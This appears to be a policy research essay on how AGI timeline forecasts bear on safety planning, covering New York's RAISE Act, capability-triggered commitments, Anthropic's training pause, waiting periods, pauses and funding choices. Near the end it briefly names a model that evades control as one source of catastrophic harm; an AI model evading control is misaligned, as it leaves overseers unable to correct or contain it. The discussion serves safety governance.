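Emergency plans are much quicker to prepare, but a company needs one before an incident happens. New York's RAISE Act, a new state law on the most advanced AI models, shows why. The act's detailed rules, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Staff who first have to work out which authority to tell and who may speak for the company will use up much of those 24 hours.

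Testing a model before it goes on sale can be too late, even if the tests are good. AI that takes over AI research will probably do so inside the company that built it, perhaps months before customers can use it. Amodei has therefore proposed that companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or start using one internally. He also wants government agencies or licensed outside organisations to test the models, and independent evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees. Lifland (2026) supports all three proposals on behalf of the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

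Preparing to pause or slow the whole AI field takes much longer than preparing to do so for American companies alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argues that society may need the option to buy time but lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down, with little lead time.

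A government can order its own companies to stop much sooner than it can negotiate an agreement with China that each side can check. The domestic order could therefore wait for a reliable warning, but work on the agreement can't, because years of negotiation would have to fit between the warning and the danger. The agreement probably matters more, since Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

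Building the ability to pause also requires much smaller sacrifices than pausing. A planner who thinks a pause would be a mistake today can still support the inspections and legal powers that would make one possible later.

Forethought's research note lists detailed plans that use present techniques among its strategies, and says they are most valuable on short timelines, when people will have to rely on methods that are ready to use. Such a plan might set out how a company would monitor its AI researchers with tools it already has. If AGI takes ten more years, better tools will replace these, but the company will have lost only a few months of a small team's time.

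### Work that takes years to pay off

Forethought gives three examples of work that is more valuable if AGI takes longer: outreach to school and university students, support for political candidates in junior posts, and building a strong AI safety community in China. The longer such work takes, the more a schedule correction raises its value. In the running example, using the uncertain overrun ratio, the chance of finishing before AGI changes as follows:

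| Work, with an illustrative lead time | Original forecast | Corrected forecast | Increase in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate, 5 years | 39% | 57% | About 1.5 times |
| AI safety community in China, 9 years | 16% | 35% | About 2.3 times |
| Junior politician's rise to a powerful post, 12 years | 8% | 26% | About 3 times |

Junior politicians have the longest wait because most of the value that Forethought has in mind comes from the more influential posts they may hold later. A state legislator may still do some good in a first post, perhaps by sponsoring a law like New York's. State legislatures have recently passed some of the main American laws on frontier AI, so a supporter who values state posts for their own sake has less reason to care about the median timeline.

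Building a safety community in China is more useful if AGI comes late, for two reasons. The community is more likely to be established by then, and China is more likely to be leading, which makes the safety views of Chinese companies and officials matter more. In the Forethought note, Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage at 10% if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, and at 30% if that happens by 2035.

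Student outreach covers a wide range of lead times. A final-year computer science student could be doing useful safety work within two years, while a fifteen-year-old may need ten. If an organisation's median timeline gets shorter, it could move outreach money from schools to universities. Cancelling all its outreach would needlessly give up the students who could contribute soonest.

Doctorates and new research fields also produce some of their value early, so they depend less on the median. A doctoral student can publish before finishing and leave if AGI looks close. The founders of a new field can publish its basic questions long before it has hundreds of researchers.

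### Commitments that wait for a capability

Some companies, such as Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy, promise to add safeguards when their models reach a certain level of ability. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei explained that Anthropic measures categories of risk as its models grow and must adopt stricter security and deployment measures when the models reach set points.

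Anthropic added a simpler commitment in November 2026. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making AI more capable. The rule doesn't depend on a forecast, so it doesn't have to change when the median timeline does. If Anthropic trains such a model every two months, the wait will apply six times a year, and if progress stalls, it won't apply at all. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short.

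The preparation does need a date. Suppose a company promises strong security once a model passes a certain test, the security takes a year to build, and models will pass the test about halfway between now and AGI. If the company starts work now, the chance that a model passes before the security is ready equals the chance of AGI within two years, which is 19% in the original forecast, 15% with the uncertain overrun ratio and 8% if every duration is multiplied by 1.5. If the company waits until a model passes before starting work, the security will be a year late.

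It can still keep the promise by stopping until the safeguard is ready. Anthropic did something similar in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the company put off the main stage of training because it decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. A company that can't accept a delay will be tempted to weaken the promise instead, especially when rivals are only a few months behind. Preparing the safeguard early removes that temptation as well as the risk.

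Triggers also have to come early enough. Testing a finished model is too late to protect its weights, since a thief can copy them as soon as they exist. Security commitments therefore need a trigger before training, such as a prediction of what the next model will be able to do. This still requires forecasting, but only a few months ahead.

Someone also has to decide whether a model is safe enough. Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland agrees that governments should have the power to block dangerous models, but expects disputes over their decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could check compliance with such a cap without agreeing on how dangerous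 a model is.

### Laws that start on a fixed date

Legislators have to choose a date for AI rules to take effect. New York chose 1 January 2027, according to the State Senate's official text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The European Union has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

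The table gives forecasters' probabilities that advanced AI will arrive before each date, with a different milestone in each column. Lifland and colleagues forecast Top-Expert-Dominating AI, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Ord forecasts transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts forecast a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

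| Start date | Law | Lifland and colleagues | Ord | Panel's experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Up to about 1% | Less than 1% | Less than 0.1% |
| 2 December 2027 | EU high-risk duties, first group | 32–62% | 3% | 0.1% |
| January 2028 | Illinois audits | 35–65% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 August 2028 | EU high-risk duties, second group | 55–82% | 6% | 0.4% |

Only the 35–65% range comes directly from a forecaster. The other figures for Lifland and colleagues come from lognormal curves through the two ends of that range, with the running example's log-spread of 0.8. The last two columns come from curves fitted to the forecasters' later dates. The experts' true figures could be several times higher and still be very small.

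If the experts are right, none of these start dates matters much for AGI, and legislators can concentrate on writing laws that are easy to update. The dates matter a great deal if Lifland and colleagues are right, because they expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, after New York's law takes effect and probably before the first Illinois audit. On their forecast, a law would have to be between 1.5 and 2.9 times as good to justify starting in January 2028 instead of January 2027, compared with only about 3% better on Ord's.

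New York's law will therefore be in force in time, but it may not have much effect. It applies fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They must publish how they will identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and protect unreleased model weights. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of these models, normally every three months. These summaries are the most useful part of the law if the early forecasts are right, because they cover AI systems that do research inside a company and are never sold.

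However, the companies set their own thresholds for danger. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The new state office won't have to publish its first annual report until 2028. If the early forecasts are right, much of the period the report is meant to help with could be over by then.

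The EU's duties need a different test. The first group covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the second covers AI built into products such as medical devices. An unfair recruitment system can harm people even with today's AI, so someone certain that AGI will arrive in 2060 could still object to postponing the duties. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 wouldn't rely on recruitment rules to make it safe.

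New laws also take time to come into force. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it on 19 December, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) records, nine months before it takes effect. The law will thus take effect about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it. On the same schedule, a law passed in December 2026 would take effect in mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues' forecast implies at least an even chance of AGI by then, so a legislator who shares it should look for powers the government already has.

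### Delaying AGI is different from lengthening a forecast

A later forecast changes what a planner believes about when AGI will arrive, but only an actual delay gives anyone more time to prepare. Suppose AGI will arrive in three years and a safeguard will take three years and two months to build. The safeguard will be two months late even if the planner moves the median forecast from four years to six. If a government or company delays AGI by four months, the safeguard will be ready two months early.

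The AI Futures Project wants a delay of this kind. Its *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when companies in a given country, or worldwide, develop AI above a certain level of capability. The group also proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan would slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. Anyone who mistook the 2040 target for the group's forecast would badly misjudge the near-term risk.

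Anthropic postponed training by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, but this delays dangerous capabilities by much less, because smaller-scale research continued and researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they have. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling gives a median delay of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low.

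Waiting periods for using new models in AI research would probably do more. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days at first. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) separately estimates the effect on when superintelligence (ASI) arrives.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model put off by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
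| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to a Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to a Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5–5 months to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

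A 60-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 60 days because it applies to each new model. The total delay still falls short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might bring because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Their estimates agree well with Lifland's, but this is weak confirmation because both used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. That model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration METR reported in November.

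A real delay of a few months can matter as much as a much larger change to the forecast. In the running example, delaying every date in the corrected forecast by 126 days lowers the chance of AGI within two years from 15% to 11%. The correction itself lowered that chance by about as much, even though it moved the median by two years. A three-day delay would lower it by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

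But a postponement meant mainly to improve security and alignment is better judged by those improvements than by how many days it delays AGI. If six weeks of work prevent a theft, the postponement was worthwhile even if AGI arrives on the same day it would have otherwise. A delay of two or three days does little to make up for training the model in January with security that a capable government can still break.

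Planners also have to decide whether their forecast should include the chance of a deliberate slowdown. Someone deciding whether to support a pause should leave it out, because a likely pause would push back the forecast date and make the pause seem less necessary. Someone deciding whether to start a doctorate should include it. In the corrected forecast, a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough for the student to finish would raise the chance of finishing before AGI from 57% to 66%. The November forecasts assume no substantial slowdown, so they suit the decision about a pause better than the one about a doctorate.

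### Decisions that need both numbers

A funder has to decide how much to spend soon and what to do with the rest. Suppose extra spending in each period has logarithmically diminishing returns, and money spent for the next two years has three times the leverage of money spent for later. The best share to spend on the next two years is then

3 × p / (3 × p + 1 − p)

where p is the chance of AGI within two years. This gives 41% in the original forecast, 35% with the uncertain overrun ratio and 21% if every duration is multiplied by 1.5. The funder needs to know how the forecaster made the correction, because the last two forecasts have the same median.

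How best to spend the remaining money depends on the median. Under the original forecast, a ten-year project has to be worth about three times as much as a five-year project to be the better choice, but with the uncertain overrun ratio it has to be worth only 1.8 times as much. A funder who knew only the risk of early arrival could decide how much to save but would know little about which long projects to start.

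Forethought points out that shares in today's leading AI companies are most useful to a funder if AGI comes soon, because a slump or new competitors could reduce their value later. But if AGI does come soon, the funder will have little time to spend the profits well. Funders who hold such shares should therefore arrange in advance to make grants that organisations could use within weeks.

Whether to pursue an international agreement to limit AI also depends on both numbers. Suppose it would take four years to negotiate the agreement and set up a way to check that countries comply. If work starts now, the chance of finishing before AGI is 50% in the original forecast and 65% in the corrected one. If work starts a year from now, the chances fall to 39% and 57%. Supporters and opponents can therefore both cite the correction. The longer median makes the agreement more worthwhile, but it also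 makes starting now less urgent, because waiting a year lowers the agreement's expected value by 12% instead of 22%.

Under either forecast, the agreement has no chance of being ready within the next two years. During that period, governments need the domestic power to pause AI development, and the risk of early AGI determines how much that power is worth. A government that puts all its effort into the agreement because the median is six years away would have no protection if AGI arrived within four years.

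### Measures said to be worthwhile at any date

Some campaigners for a pause think most changes in AGI forecasts shouldn't change anyone's plans. They believe the risk is already high enough to justify stopping, whatever the current median is. They also think a plan that needs revising after every new model is too fragile, and that people should choose one that works across a wide range of dates.

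They also think that paying attention to forecasts does harm. Some people treat the median as a deadline, abandon promising projects that might not have had their greatest effect until 2029, and spend months looking for faster ones, which usually turn out to be worse. They ignore both the benefits those projects would bring before the median and the chance that AGI arrives after it.

One reply is that most people who will make important decisions about AI don't yet believe it could change the world within ten years. Evidence about dates has persuaded some of them, including people in governments, to take the risk seriously. Specific forecasts may also make people less fatalistic by showing them how much time they have to act. Someone could accept these reasons for publishing forecasts and still ignore small changes to the median in their own plans.

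A measure can do more good than harm whenever AGI arrives and still not be the best use of money or staff for any arrival date. For example, a small organisation may find it worthwhile both to train officials to handle emergencies and to support student groups, but which it should do first still depends partly on the chance of early arrival and the median timeline.

Incident reporting is among the measures most likely to be worthwhile whenever AGI arrives. New York's definition of a catastrophic risk covers AI that contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm could come from a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model that evades control, none of which requires AGI. Reporting costs a large company little, and if AGI comes late, a state office that has read a few years of reports will write better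 rules.

A pause would apply to AI at almost any level of ability, but whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on when AGI arrives. A one-year pause starting now would delay progress in medicine and other fields by a year. Lifland and colleagues would expect it to prevent a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028, several hundred times the roughly 0.1% given by the curve fitted to the panel's experts. The date still matters even if, as campaigners can reasonably argue, AI could cause a catastrophe well before AGI or a pause is easier to start now than later.
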